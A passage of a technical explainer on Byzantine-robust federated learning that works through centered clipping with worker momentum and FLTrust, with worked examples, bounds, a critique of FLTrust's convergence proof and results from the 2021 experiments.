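RSA's strongest guarantees require strongly convex losses, so they do not cover neural networks. Karimireddy and colleagues designed centered clipping for any smooth loss. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, called worker momentum, and the server limits how far each client's vector can be from the previous aggregate. The method is meant to fix two problems with the baseline rules. Most of them can miss the right result even without an attacker, and all of them let small errors build up over many rounds.

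### Missing the mean with no attacker present

Gradient descent needs the mean of the honest gradients, but the median, the geometric median and Krum return a vector near the middle of the group, which can differ from the mean. If an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but all three rules return either +1 or −1, however many clients take part.

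A skewed distribution causes the same problem. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of the density $3/x^4$ for $x \ge 1$, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Adding clients does not close this gap. The researchers argue that such long tails are common in imbalanced datasets and in language tasks.

In a test on imbalanced MNIST, the three rules learned only the two most common digits, so their accuracy stopped near 75%, the combined share of those digits. The test had 16 honest clients with shuffled data, each using a batch of one image.

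Centered clipping and the trimmed mean had no such ceiling, but this result shows little about clipping itself. By default, the trimmed mean drops as many values as there are malicious clients. There were none here, so it became the plain average. Centered clipping also becomes the plain average when no vector exceeds the clipping radius.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that larger batches solve the problem if the data is IID. In their version of the test, with 20 honest clients and shuffled data, the three rules reached 97.7% to 98.6%, against 98.8% for the plain average. When they sorted the data by digit before dividing it, the three rules fell to between 80% and 90%, while centered clipping stayed at 98.8%.

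### Errors that build up over rounds

A time-coupled attack such as "a little is enough" keeps its updates within the spread of the honest updates in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no permutation-invariant algorithm can fully overcome such attacks. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if shuffling the gradients of any round among the clients would not change its result. This class includes every rule that uses only the current round's gradients, and therefore all the baseline rules.

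Let $\delta$ be the malicious fraction, $\sigma^2$ the variance of one client's gradient, and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss. For any permutation-invariant algorithm and enough clients, there is a strongly convex problem on which the model $\tilde{x}_t$ after $t$ rounds has an error of at least the order of

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_t)] - f(x^*) \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

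More rounds do not reduce this error, and it grows without limit as the curvature $\mu$ goes to zero.

The proof constructs two problems in which the server receives the same gradients but the right answers differ. An example has 1,000 clients and $\delta = 0.12$.

- In problem A, every client is honest. A client's gradient is usually $\mu x$, but with probability 2% it is $\mu x - 7.1\sigma$. The average gradient is $\mu x - 0.14\sigma$, so the best model is $x = 0.14\sigma/\mu$.
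- In problem B, every honest gradient is exactly $\mu x$, so the best model is $x = 0$. In each round, about 20 of the 120 malicious clients send $\mu x - 7.1\sigma$.

In both problems the server receives about 980 copies of one value and 20 of the other. An algorithm that ignores which client sent which value must give the same answer to both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

A server that tracks clients can distinguish the two problems. In problem A, the rare gradients come from different clients each time, and any one client sends one about every 50 rounds. In problem B, they all come from the same 120 clients, each sending one about every six rounds.

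This result still applies to centered clipping without momentum. The last aggregate doesn't show which client sent which update, so the rule is still permutation-invariant. In a CIFAR-10 test with the "a little is enough" attack, its accuracy fell markedly, as did the accuracy of the baseline rules. Worker momentum adds the missing history for each client.

### The clipping rule

Let $x_i$ be the vector that client $i$ sends, and let $v_0$ be the reference point, by default the previous round's aggregate. In each iteration the server takes every client's difference from the current point, $d_i = x_i - v_l$, shortens it to $c_i$ if necessary, and adds the average of the results:

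$$c_i = d_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\right), \qquad v_{l+1} = v_l + \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

where $\tau$ is the clipping radius. A difference of length $\tau$ or less counts in full. The server shortens a longer one to length $\tau$ and keeps its direction. By default there is only one iteration, so $v_1$ is the new aggregate.

The same five vectors as in the earlier example show the effect. The reference point is (1,0) and $\tau = 1$.

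| Client | Vector sent | Difference from (1,0) | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Honest B | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.2, −0.6) | 0.63 | (−0.2, −0.6) |
| Honest C | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Honest D | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Malicious M | (−29, 40) | (−30, 40) | 50 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The mean of the last column is (−0.08, 0.32), so the new aggregate is (0.92, 0.32). This is 0.18 from the honest mean of (1.05, 0.2), while the plain average was about ten units away.

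M's contribution is one fifth of (−0.6, 0.8), so its length is 0.2. In general, one client can move the aggregate by at most $\tau/n$ per iteration, and $q$ malicious clients that agree on a direction can move it by $q\tau/n$. RSA limits a client's influence on each parameter separately, while clipping limits the length of the whole vector.

Centered clipping never reduces a client's weight to zero, which *FedSECA* (2024) describes as a way to let all the diverse updates contribute. A malicious client can therefore still shift the aggregate by up to $\tau/n$ in every round, however extreme its messages are.

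#### More than one iteration

A second iteration starts from the result of the first. In the example it gives (0.88, 0.39), and many more iterations would settle near (0.85, 0.42). That point is 0.30 from the honest mean, farther than the result of one iteration. Repeating the step helps when the reference point is far from the honest mean, but here it was already close, and each repetition let M influence the result again.

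The iterations converge to the point that minimises a sum of Huber losses, each applied to the distance from one client's vector. Zhao, Yu and Wan's rule computes this kind of aggregate directly. With a very large radius, this aggregate is the mean, and as the radius shrinks to zero, it becomes the geometric median. Centered clipping with many iterations and a small radius therefore fails on skewed data, as the geometric median does.

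#### Cost and secure aggregation

One iteration of centered clipping computes one distance per client, so its running time grows in proportion to $n$, while Krum's grows with $n^2$ because it compares every pair of clients.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences. However, the differences must be clipped before they are summed. If the clients clip their own vectors, a malicious client can skip that step, so the protocol would have to enforce the length limit on vectors that the server can't see.

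### Worker momentum

The full procedure has four steps in each round.

1. The server sends the current model $x$ to every client.
2. Each honest client computes a gradient $g_i$ on a random batch and updates its momentum, $m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)g_i + \beta m_i$, which starts at zero.
3. Each honest client sends $m_i$. A malicious client may send anything.
4. The server clips these vectors around its previous aggregate to get $\hat{m}$, sets $x \leftarrow x - \eta\hat{m}$ with learning rate $\eta$, and keeps $\hat{m}$ as the next reference point.

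The momentum averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients, which is 10 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 for $\beta = 0.99$. Because the noise in an honest client's gradients is independent from round to round, much of it cancels in the average. If the model moves slowly, the variance of the momentum settles at $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times that of a single gradient. The standard deviation is therefore 23% of a single gradient's for $\beta = 0.9$ and 7% for $\beta = 0.99$.

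Momentum averages gradients over rounds, which reduces their noise but not a constant shift. An attack that moves every message by one standard deviation of an honest gradient is hard to detect among raw gradients. Among momentum vectors, the same shift is more than four standard deviations from the mean with $\beta = 0.9$, and 14 with $\beta = 0.99$. To stay hidden, the attacker has to shrink the shift in the same proportion, which reduces the damage in each round.

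The clients must do the averaging. If the server averaged its own aggregates over time, each aggregate would already contain the shift, with no record of which client caused it. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work that also found that momentum at the server cannot replace momentum at the clients. They add that a malicious client can estimate the reference point if it knows the learning rate, which later attacks exploit.

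Momentum also has a drawback, because its average includes gradients computed on older models. If the model changes quickly, the average lags behind the current gradient. The convergence proof limits this error by making $1-\beta$ depend on the learning rate.

### What counts as a robust aggregator

Earlier guarantees often promised only that the result would stay bounded. Karimireddy and colleagues set a stricter standard. Suppose the honest vectors are independent and the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most $\rho^2$. Let $\bar{x}$ be the honest mean. An aggregation rule with output $\hat{x}$ is a $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robust aggregator if, for every malicious fraction $\delta$ up to $\delta_{\max}$,

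$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2$$

The rule must return the exact mean if there are no malicious clients or if all honest vectors are equal. The median, the geometric median and Krum fail the first condition. No rule can improve on the order $\delta\rho^2$, because malicious clients can imitate rare honest vectors, as in problem B. If more than half of the clients are malicious, the error can be arbitrarily large.

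Theorem IV shows that centered clipping meets this standard. If at most 10% of the clients are malicious and the honest vectors are IID, then after $l$ iterations from any starting point $v_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v_l - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \le 3\,(9.7\delta)^l\; \mathbb{E}\lVert v_0 - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

The first term is the error left over from the starting point. At $\delta = 0.04$ it shrinks by more than half with every iteration, but at $\delta = 0.1$ it shrinks by only 3%. The theorem's corollary prescribes $100\log(3B^2/\delta\rho^2)$ iterations from a start with expected squared error $B^2$. With 10% malicious clients and $B^2 = 100\rho^2$, that is about 800 iterations. If $B^2$ is at most $\rho^2$, one iteration is enough.

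The constant 4000 makes the second term of the bound very loose. At $\delta = 0.1$ it allows a squared error of $400\rho^2$, or a distance of $20\rho$. Picking one honest client at random would give an expected squared error of at most $\rho^2$, and the bound improves on this only if fewer than one client in 4,000 is malicious. So the bound shows how the error grows with $\delta$ and $\rho$, but not that the error is small.

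Most of the constant comes from allowing an arbitrary starting point. If the server has a good reference point that is independent of the honest vectors, the proof bounds the aggregate's squared distance from their expected value after one iteration by $8\delta B^2 + 22\delta\rho^2$. With 10% malicious clients and $B = \rho$, the bound is $3\rho^2$. In practice the reference point is not fully independent, because the last aggregate and the current momentum vectors contain some of the same gradients.

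The proof for an arbitrary starting point covers a slightly different procedure, which divides the clients at random, runs the iterations on two thirds of them to find a reference point, and takes one last step with the remaining third. Karimireddy and colleagues call the division a technicality and expect the ordinary procedure to have similar guarantees, but they don't prove this.

They also left better constants to future work. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) adapts the theorem to vectors that are not random and still requires $\delta \le 0.1$. Its constant is 8000, but the paper measures the spread of honest vectors from their mean instead of between pairs. For IID vectors, the squared distance between pairs is twice as large, so this constant is equivalent to the original theorem's.

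### The convergence rate

Combining worker momentum with any robust aggregator gives a guarantee for the whole training run. After $T$ rounds, leaving out constants and smaller terms,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(x_{t-1}) \rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

The left side is the average squared length of the true gradient. It goes to zero as training continues, so the permanent error of permutation-invariant rules is gone. Unlike RSA's main theorems, this result does not need a convex loss, but it does need a smooth loss, gradients with bounded variance, IID data and a fixed set of malicious clients. It guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which could be a saddle point rather than a minimum.

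Without attackers, doubling the number of clients $n$ halves the number of rounds needed. With a malicious fraction $\delta$, the gain levels off once $n$ is well above $1/\delta$. At 10% malicious clients, going from 10 clients to 1,000 only about halves the required rounds. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) restates the rate as the number of rounds needed to reduce the gradient's length to $\varepsilon$. The leading terms grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many rounds.

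The simplified rate also omits the constant $c$. The full theorem has a factor of $1 + c\delta n$, which is 8,001 for $c = 4000$ and two malicious clients. With this factor, the theorem guarantees a given accuracy only after at least 8,000 times as many rounds as without attackers. In practice, training takes far fewer rounds, so an operator can't use the theorem to decide how long to train.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of order $T^{-2/3}$, for a corrected form of momentum. Each client computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the current model and one at the previous model, and uses their difference to bring its old average up to date. This doubles the gradient computations and requires a stronger smoothness assumption. Ordinary worker momentum is still used for neural networks. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed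 and Federated Optimization* (2026) uses it in its experiments because standard variance reduction works poorly for neural networks.

### Choosing the settings

#### The clipping radius

The proof splits the error after one iteration into three parts. $B$ is again the distance from the reference point to the expected value of the honest vectors.

- Clipping honest vectors biases the mean. The squared bias is of order $(\rho^2 + B^2)^2/\tau^2$, so it grows as the radius shrinks.
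- Random variation among the honest clients contributes at most about $\rho^2/n$, whatever the radius.
- Malicious clients contribute about $\delta^2(\tau^2 + B^2)$, which grows with the radius.

The best compromise is a $\tau$ of order $\sqrt{(\rho^2 + B^2)/\delta}$. With 10% malicious clients and $B = \rho$, the formula in the proof gives a $\tau$ of about $10.5\rho$, so very few honest vectors would be clipped. At this $\tau$, the malicious clients can together move the aggregate by about $\rho$ in one iteration.

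The example round shows the effect of other choices. Each row is the result of one iteration, and the honest mean is (1.05, 0.2).

| Reference point | τ | New aggregate | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.99, 0.03) | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.92, 0.32) | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | (−0.16, 1.76) | 2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 100 | (−4.96, 8.16) | 10.0 |
| (−5, 8) | 1 | (−4.63, 7.53) | 9.3 |
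| (−5, 8) | 10 | (−1.48, 3.52) | 4.2 |

With a good reference point, too large a radius lets M reverse the sign of the first parameter, and at $\tau = 100$ clipping provides no defence. A radius of 0.1 seems harmless here only because the reference point was already close. At that radius, the aggregate can't move more than 0.1 per iteration, so it falls behind whenever the honest mean changes quickly.

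With a poor reference point, even $\tau = 1$ is too small. The aggregate moves about 0.6 towards the honest clients and is still more than nine units away from them. A larger radius lets the aggregate recover faster but gives M more influence. A server that starts without a good reference point should therefore run several iterations in its first rounds, or progress will be slow at first.

The server can't calculate the best radius, because it knows neither $\rho$ nor $\delta$, and $\rho$ changes during training. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues describe how to adapt the radius automatically as an important open question, and later work has proposed several methods. To set a fixed radius, an operator can estimate $\rho$ in a pilot run with trusted clients. The length of a gradient depends on the model and the batch size, so a radius chosen for one task may not suit another.

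#### Momentum and the radius

The choice of $\beta$ affects the radius $\tau$. Many software libraries use the form $m_i \leftarrow g_i + \beta m_i$, without the factor $1-\beta$. The resulting vector is $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long as in the averaged form, or ten times as long for $\beta = 0.9$. An operator who switches from this form to the averaged one must multiply $\tau$ by $1-\beta$ and divide the learning rate by $1-\beta$ to get the same result.

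Karimireddy and colleagues used $\tau = 100$ with the library form at every $\beta$. Their bucketing paper uses $\tau = 10/(1-\beta)$, a scaling that suits the library form. In the averaged form, the two rules give these radii:

| β | Honest spread (one gradient = 1) | τ, 2021 rule | τ, bucketing paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 1 | 10 |

The two rules give the same radius at $\beta = 0.9$ and differ by a factor of ten at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.99$. Karimireddy and colleagues justify the 2021 rule by saying that $\tau$ should be proportional to the variance of the updates, but in their proof $\tau$ is proportional to the standard deviation. A radius that was proportional to the standard deviation and equalled 10 at $\beta = 0.9$ would be about 44 at $\beta = 0$ and 3 at $\beta = 0.99$, between the values the two rules give.

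In theory, the learning rate should be smaller and $\beta$ higher as the malicious fraction grows. Karimireddy and colleagues tested $\beta$ values of 0, 0.9 and 0.99 and found that larger momentum made training more stable. With $\beta = 0.99$, however, each client needs a few hundred rounds before the noise in its average falls to the level the formula predicts.

Later comparisons do not always test the full method. *FedSECA* tested centered clipping with $\tau = 100$ and three iterations, but reset the momentum in every global round for a fair comparison with other rules. Without momentum that lasts across rounds, the lower bound on permutation-invariant algorithms applies again, so a poor result in such a test is not evidence against the full method.

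### The 2021 experiments

The main experiment trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (full passes through the data). The 25 clients had IID data, and each used batches of 32 images. The learning rate was 0.1 until epoch 75 and 0.01 afterwards. The attacks were bit flipping (another name for sign flipping), label flipping, "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation.

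Centered clipping gave the best accuracy in almost every case. Under the "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation attacks, its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. Momentum generally helped the baseline rules too.

The main text gives five malicious clients, or 11 for inner-product manipulation, but the appendix gives 11 for the whole experiment. Two details in the appendix support 11, at least for "a little is enough". The shift is about 1.06 standard deviations, which the attack's formula produces for 11 malicious clients, while five would produce a shift of 0.25. The comparison run without attackers used 14 clients, which is 25 minus 11.

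Theorem IV covers at most two malicious clients out of 25. Either five (20%) or 11 (44%) would exceed that limit, so the good results are empirical and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) later exceeds the limit too, using centered clipping with five malicious clients out of 25.

These attacks are also a weak test of the clipping step. In the inner-product attack, each malicious client sent −0.1 times the honest mean. With 11 such clients, a plain average still points in the right direction and has 52% of its proper length. With five clients flipping their gradients, it keeps about 60% of its length. Both attacks can defeat rules that look for the middle of the clients' updates, but they mostly just slow training with a plain average. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the plain average only without attackers, so their results don't separate the benefit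 of clipping from that of averaging with momentum.

They also tested $\tau$ = 0.1, 10 and 1000 with one, three and five iterations, all without momentum. Accuracy was good throughout, and they concluded that the method is very stable and that one iteration is a sensible default. But at a learning rate of 0.1, a vector of length 1,000 would move the model by 100 in a single step. Ordinary gradients are almost certainly far shorter, so $\tau = 1000$ probably clipped nothing. If accuracy was still good without clipping, plain averaging could probably have withstood the attack too.

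A smaller test provides clearer evidence for clipping. Four of ten clients sent random noise with a standard deviation of $10^8$, which would ruin a plain average. Centered clipping with $\tau = 100$ withstood this attack even without momentum. Safeguard, a competing method that uses past rounds to identify and remove suspicious clients, failed because it excludes a client only from the round after the attack. It still applies each bad message once, and one was enough to ruin the model.

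In most of these experiments, clients sent a vector after every batch. In a separate test on MNIST, clients took 1, 2, 8 or 32 local steps between messages, as they would in FedAvg. More steps improved accuracy and speed, but this test had no malicious clients.

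## FLTrust: weighting clients by agreement with trusted data

RSA compares each client with the server's current model, and centered clipping compares it with the last aggregate. Malicious clients may already have influenced both. FLTrust adds a root dataset, a small set of clean, labelled examples that the server collects itself and the clients can't alter.

Cao and colleagues used 100 root examples by default, few enough for staff to label by hand. They cite the example of Google, whose employees typed on the company's keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. Fang and colleagues had earlier used a clean dataset to remove suspicious updates, but their method failed in many cases. FLTrust instead uses its root dataset to weight and rescale updates.

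### One round of FLTrust

A round begins as in FedAvg. The server sends the global model $w$ to the clients, and each client $i$ returns its update $g_i$. Five steps follow.

1. The server trains a copy of $w$ on the root dataset, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the clients. The resulting change is the server update $g_0$.
2. For each client, the server computes the cosine similarity between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

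$$c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}$$

3. The client's trust score is $TS_i = \max(0, c_i)$, so a negative similarity becomes zero.
4. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own, $\bar g_i = \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i$.
5. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and sets the global model to $w + \alpha g$:

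$$g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

The server uses its own update only for comparison and leaves it out of the average. It also ignores the size of each client's dataset, so a client can't gain weight by overstating how much data it has.

FLTrust keeps no record of clients between rounds. A client that scored 0 in one round can score 1 in the next, and a small, consistent shift can pass every time. FLTrust does not include worker momentum, which would make such a shift easier to detect.

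The formulas are undefined in two cases. If every trust score is zero, the last step divides by zero, and an update of length zero has no direction to compare. An implementation needs a rule for each, such as skipping the round in the first case and giving the client a score of zero in the second.

FLTrust adds no work for clients. Each round, the server does one additional training run and computes one similarity and one length per client, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of clients. The server also needs access to each client's separate update, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

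### The example round

Suppose the server update in the example round is (1,0).

| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Honest C | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Honest D | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Malicious M | (−29, 40) | −0.59 | 0 | (−0.59, 0.81) |

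The trust scores add up to 3.2, and the weighted average is (0.825, 0.15). M has no effect, whereas under centered clipping it moved the aggregate by 0.2. The result points in almost the same direction as the honest mean of (1.05, 0.2) but is about a fifth shorter. It can't be longer than the server update, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens it further.

Suppose M sends (0.6, −0.8) instead. Its trust score is 0.6, and the aggregate becomes (0.789, 0). M's update is now the mirror image of D's, so the two have equal scores and cancel in the second parameter. The server can't tell which is honest, because both are at the same angle to its own update. FLTrust therefore filters direction only in part, because any update less than 90 degrees from the server update has some influence.

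Whatever the clients send, two limits hold in every round where at least one score is positive. The aggregate is never longer than the server update, and it never points away from it. Its component along the server update is

$$\lVert g_0\rVert \cdot \frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

which is always positive.

FLTrust can withstand a malicious majority because of this trade-off between direction and weight. A malicious client loses weight as its update turns further from the server update. Suppose there are nine malicious clients for every honest one, and the honest updates point exactly the same way as the server update. The formula then has a minimum of 0.48, so the aggregate's component in the direction of the server update is at least 48% of that update's length.

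The limit is weaker when honest clients score low. If they all score 0.1, the guaranteed component falls to about 5%, and a malicious client with a score of 0.2 has twice the weight of an honest one. If no client is honest, the component has no positive minimum.

### What each step contributes

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with one part removed or changed at a time. They used MNIST-0.5, a version of MNIST in which half the images of each digit go to one group of ten clients and the other half are spread over the remaining 90. In the tests with attacks, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. The table gives the test error, where 0.90 is about the error from randomly guessing among ten digits.

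| Version | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaled backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Server update included, score 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
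| Root data only, no clients | 0.21 | – | – | – | – | – |

#### Setting negative scores to zero

Keeping negative scores raised the error to 0.28 even with no attacker, and every attack ruined the model. The formula suggests that the cause is the sum of scores in the denominator, which can become very small or negative. Cao and colleagues give a different reason, that an update pointing away from the server's would still harm the aggregate. But multiplying such an update by its negative score turns it back toward the server's direction, so the numerator is not the problem.

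In the example round, keeping M's score of −0.59 would give an aggregate of (1.14, 0.00), which is longer than the server update. If four malicious clients each sent (−1,0), the scores would sum to 3.2 − 4 = −0.8 and the aggregate would be (−8.3, −0.6), a long step in the wrong direction. Honest clients can also have negative scores when data is heterogeneous, which probably explains the error of 0.28 without an attack.

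#### Rescaling long updates

Without rescaling, the scaled backdoor attack raised the error to 0.94. Each malicious client multiplied its update by 100, the number of clients, so it had great influence even with a low trust score. The backdoor worked on only 8% of the trigger images, so the attack ruined the model's accuracy instead of planting a hidden backdoor. The other attacks were only slightly more damaging than they were against the full method.

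With rescaling, the multiplier has no effect. Multiplying an update by a positive number changes only its length, and the server then gives all updates the same length. The test of the full method therefore covers every positive multiplier.

#### Leaving the server update out

Training on the 100 root images alone gave an error of 0.21, compared with 0.05 when the clients took part. The clients' data is therefore useful even when a fifth of them are malicious. Adding the server update to the average with a score of 1 made results slightly worse in most tests, and with this change the adaptive attack raised the error to 0.94. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the root dataset being small and taking weight from honest clients. That fits the small increases in error, but not the much larger one under the adaptive attack.

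### Short updates and the end of training

Rescaling also enlarges short updates. An honest client that sends (0.006, 0.008), a hundredth of D's update, has the same influence as D. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so enlarging them reduces the relative weight of malicious updates.

The evidence for this step is thin. When the server shortened long updates but left short ones alone, the error was 0.06 in every test, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for the full method. The tables don't show how much results vary between runs, so a gap of 0.01 may be due to chance.

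*On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) makes a similar argument for normalising updates when training with privacy noise. If the noise is proportional to a fixed clipping threshold, it can become much larger than the clients' updates as the updates shrink. Normalising keeps the updates from becoming too small relative to the noise. In FLTrust, if the server only shortened long updates, an attacker that always sent long ones would have a similar advantage over honest clients.

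Enlarging short updates has a drawback near convergence. A client whose data the model already fits well sends a short update because little needs to change, and rescaling discards this information. The update's direction may be mostly noise from the random batch, but the update counts as much as one from a client whose data the model still fits poorly.

The scores also become less informative as the model approaches its best fit. Suppose an honest update and the server update each consist of the same true step plus independent noise, and the noise is $r$ times as long as the step. In a model with many parameters, the cosine similarity of the two updates is then about $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.5 when the noise is as long as the step and 0.1 when it is three times as long. Near the best fit, the true step shrinks faster than the noise, so the scores of honest clients fall towards zero.

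The server also limits the pace of training, because the aggregate cannot be longer than the server's update. If the model fits the root examples almost perfectly, the server's update becomes very short and training nearly stops, even if the clients' updates could still improve the model a lot.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Cao and colleagues present a guarantee for "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, that each client takes one local step per round, and that all client data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance from the best model $w^*$ after $t$ rounds should satisfy

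$$\lVert w^t - w^*\rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w^0 - w^*\rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

where

$$\rho = 1 - \Big(\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\Big), \qquad \Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{|D_0|}}\sqrt{d\log 6 + \log\tfrac{3}{\delta}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $L$ are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss, $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, and $\sigma_1$ measures the spread of gradients at $w^*$. $\Delta_2$ is a similar error term for gradients away from $w^*$.

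#### The bound never applies

The first part of the bound shrinks only if $\rho$ is positive. The theorem leaves the learning rate $\alpha$ open, but the proof in the appendix sets it to $\mu/(2L^2)$. The term $2\alpha L$ is then $\mu/L$. Since $\mu$ can't exceed $L$, and $\sqrt{1-x} \ge 1-x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + \frac{\mu}{L} \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\mu}{L} - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2} \;>\; 1$$

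So $\rho$ is always negative, even with unlimited root data, and the theorem's condition for convergence, $|1-\rho| < 1$, never holds. For $\mu/L = 0.1$, the factor $1-\rho$ is at least 1.099, which multiplies the initial distance by about 12,000 over 100 rounds.

A different learning rate doesn't help. Before the proof fixes $\alpha$, the square root is $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2L^2-\alpha\mu}$, which is at least $1-\alpha L/2$. Adding $2\alpha L$ brings the total to at least $1 + 1.5\alpha L$. This exceeds 1 for every positive $\alpha$, so Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee convergence.

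The trouble starts in the proof's first lemma, which bounds the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient by

$$3\,\lVert g_0 - \nabla F(w)\rVert + 2\,\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert$$

Even with a perfect server update, this permits an error twice as long as the true gradient, which is large enough for the aggregate to point in exactly the opposite direction to the true gradient.

A tighter proof could not establish the claim for an arbitrary number of malicious clients. Suppose all clients are malicious, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the server update is perfect. If every client sends the same vector at almost a right angle to the server update, all scores are tiny but positive. The weighted average divides by the sum of the scores, so the aggregate has the full length of the server update. The squared distance from the best model then grows by a factor of almost $1+\alpha^2$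 per round. A valid guarantee would need some condition on the honest clients.

#### The role of the root dataset

The error term $\Delta_1$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, so halving it takes four times as many root examples. The number of honest clients doesn't appear in the bound. Although the proof fails, this absence reflects how FLTrust works.

The proof assumes that the server uses its entire root dataset in every round. Under this assumption, the model can stop changing only where the server update is zero or no client has a positive score, because the aggregate otherwise has a positive component along the server update. A zero server update means that the model is at a minimum of the loss on the root data. If that loss is strongly convex, its only minimum is the model that the server would have found without any clients.

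The four honest clients from the RSA example show this in one dimension. Their individual optima are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so their joint optimum is 3. If the optimum for the root data is 3.1, the server update at 3 is positive, and only the client with optimum 6 gets a positive score. Rescaling makes its update equal to the server's. With a single parameter, every client with a positive score contributes a copy of the server update wherever the model starts, so the model settles at 3.1.

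Clients can contribute more when the model is a neural network. The network used for MNIST has well over 100,000 parameters and can fit 100 images in many different ways, so the clients' updates help determine which of these fits the model moves towards during training. This may explain why the error fell from 0.21 to 0.05 when clients took part. The server in these experiments also drew random batches from the root dataset, usually of 32 images, so its update varied from round to round.

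### The 2021 evaluation

Cao and colleagues presented FLTrust at the NDSS security conference in 2021. They tested it on six datasets:

- MNIST-0.1, in which the digits are spread evenly over the clients, and MNIST-0.5.
- Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, both divided in the same uneven way as MNIST-0.5.
- CH-MNIST, a set of 5,000 images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, also divided unevenly.
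- HAR, a set of sensor readings from the phones of 30 people, in which each person is a client and the model predicts activities such as walking or sitting.

The models were a small convolutional network for the three MNIST-type datasets, ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST, and logistic regression for HAR. HAR had 30 clients, CH-MNIST had 40, and the other datasets had 100 each. On every dataset, 20% of the clients were malicious. Training took 1,000 to 2,500 rounds.

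The next table gives test error. The last five columns show each rule's worst result under label flipping, the Krum attack, the Trim attack and the adaptive attack on FLTrust.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FedAvg, worst | Krum, worst | Trimmed mean, worst | Median, worst | FLTrust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
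| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
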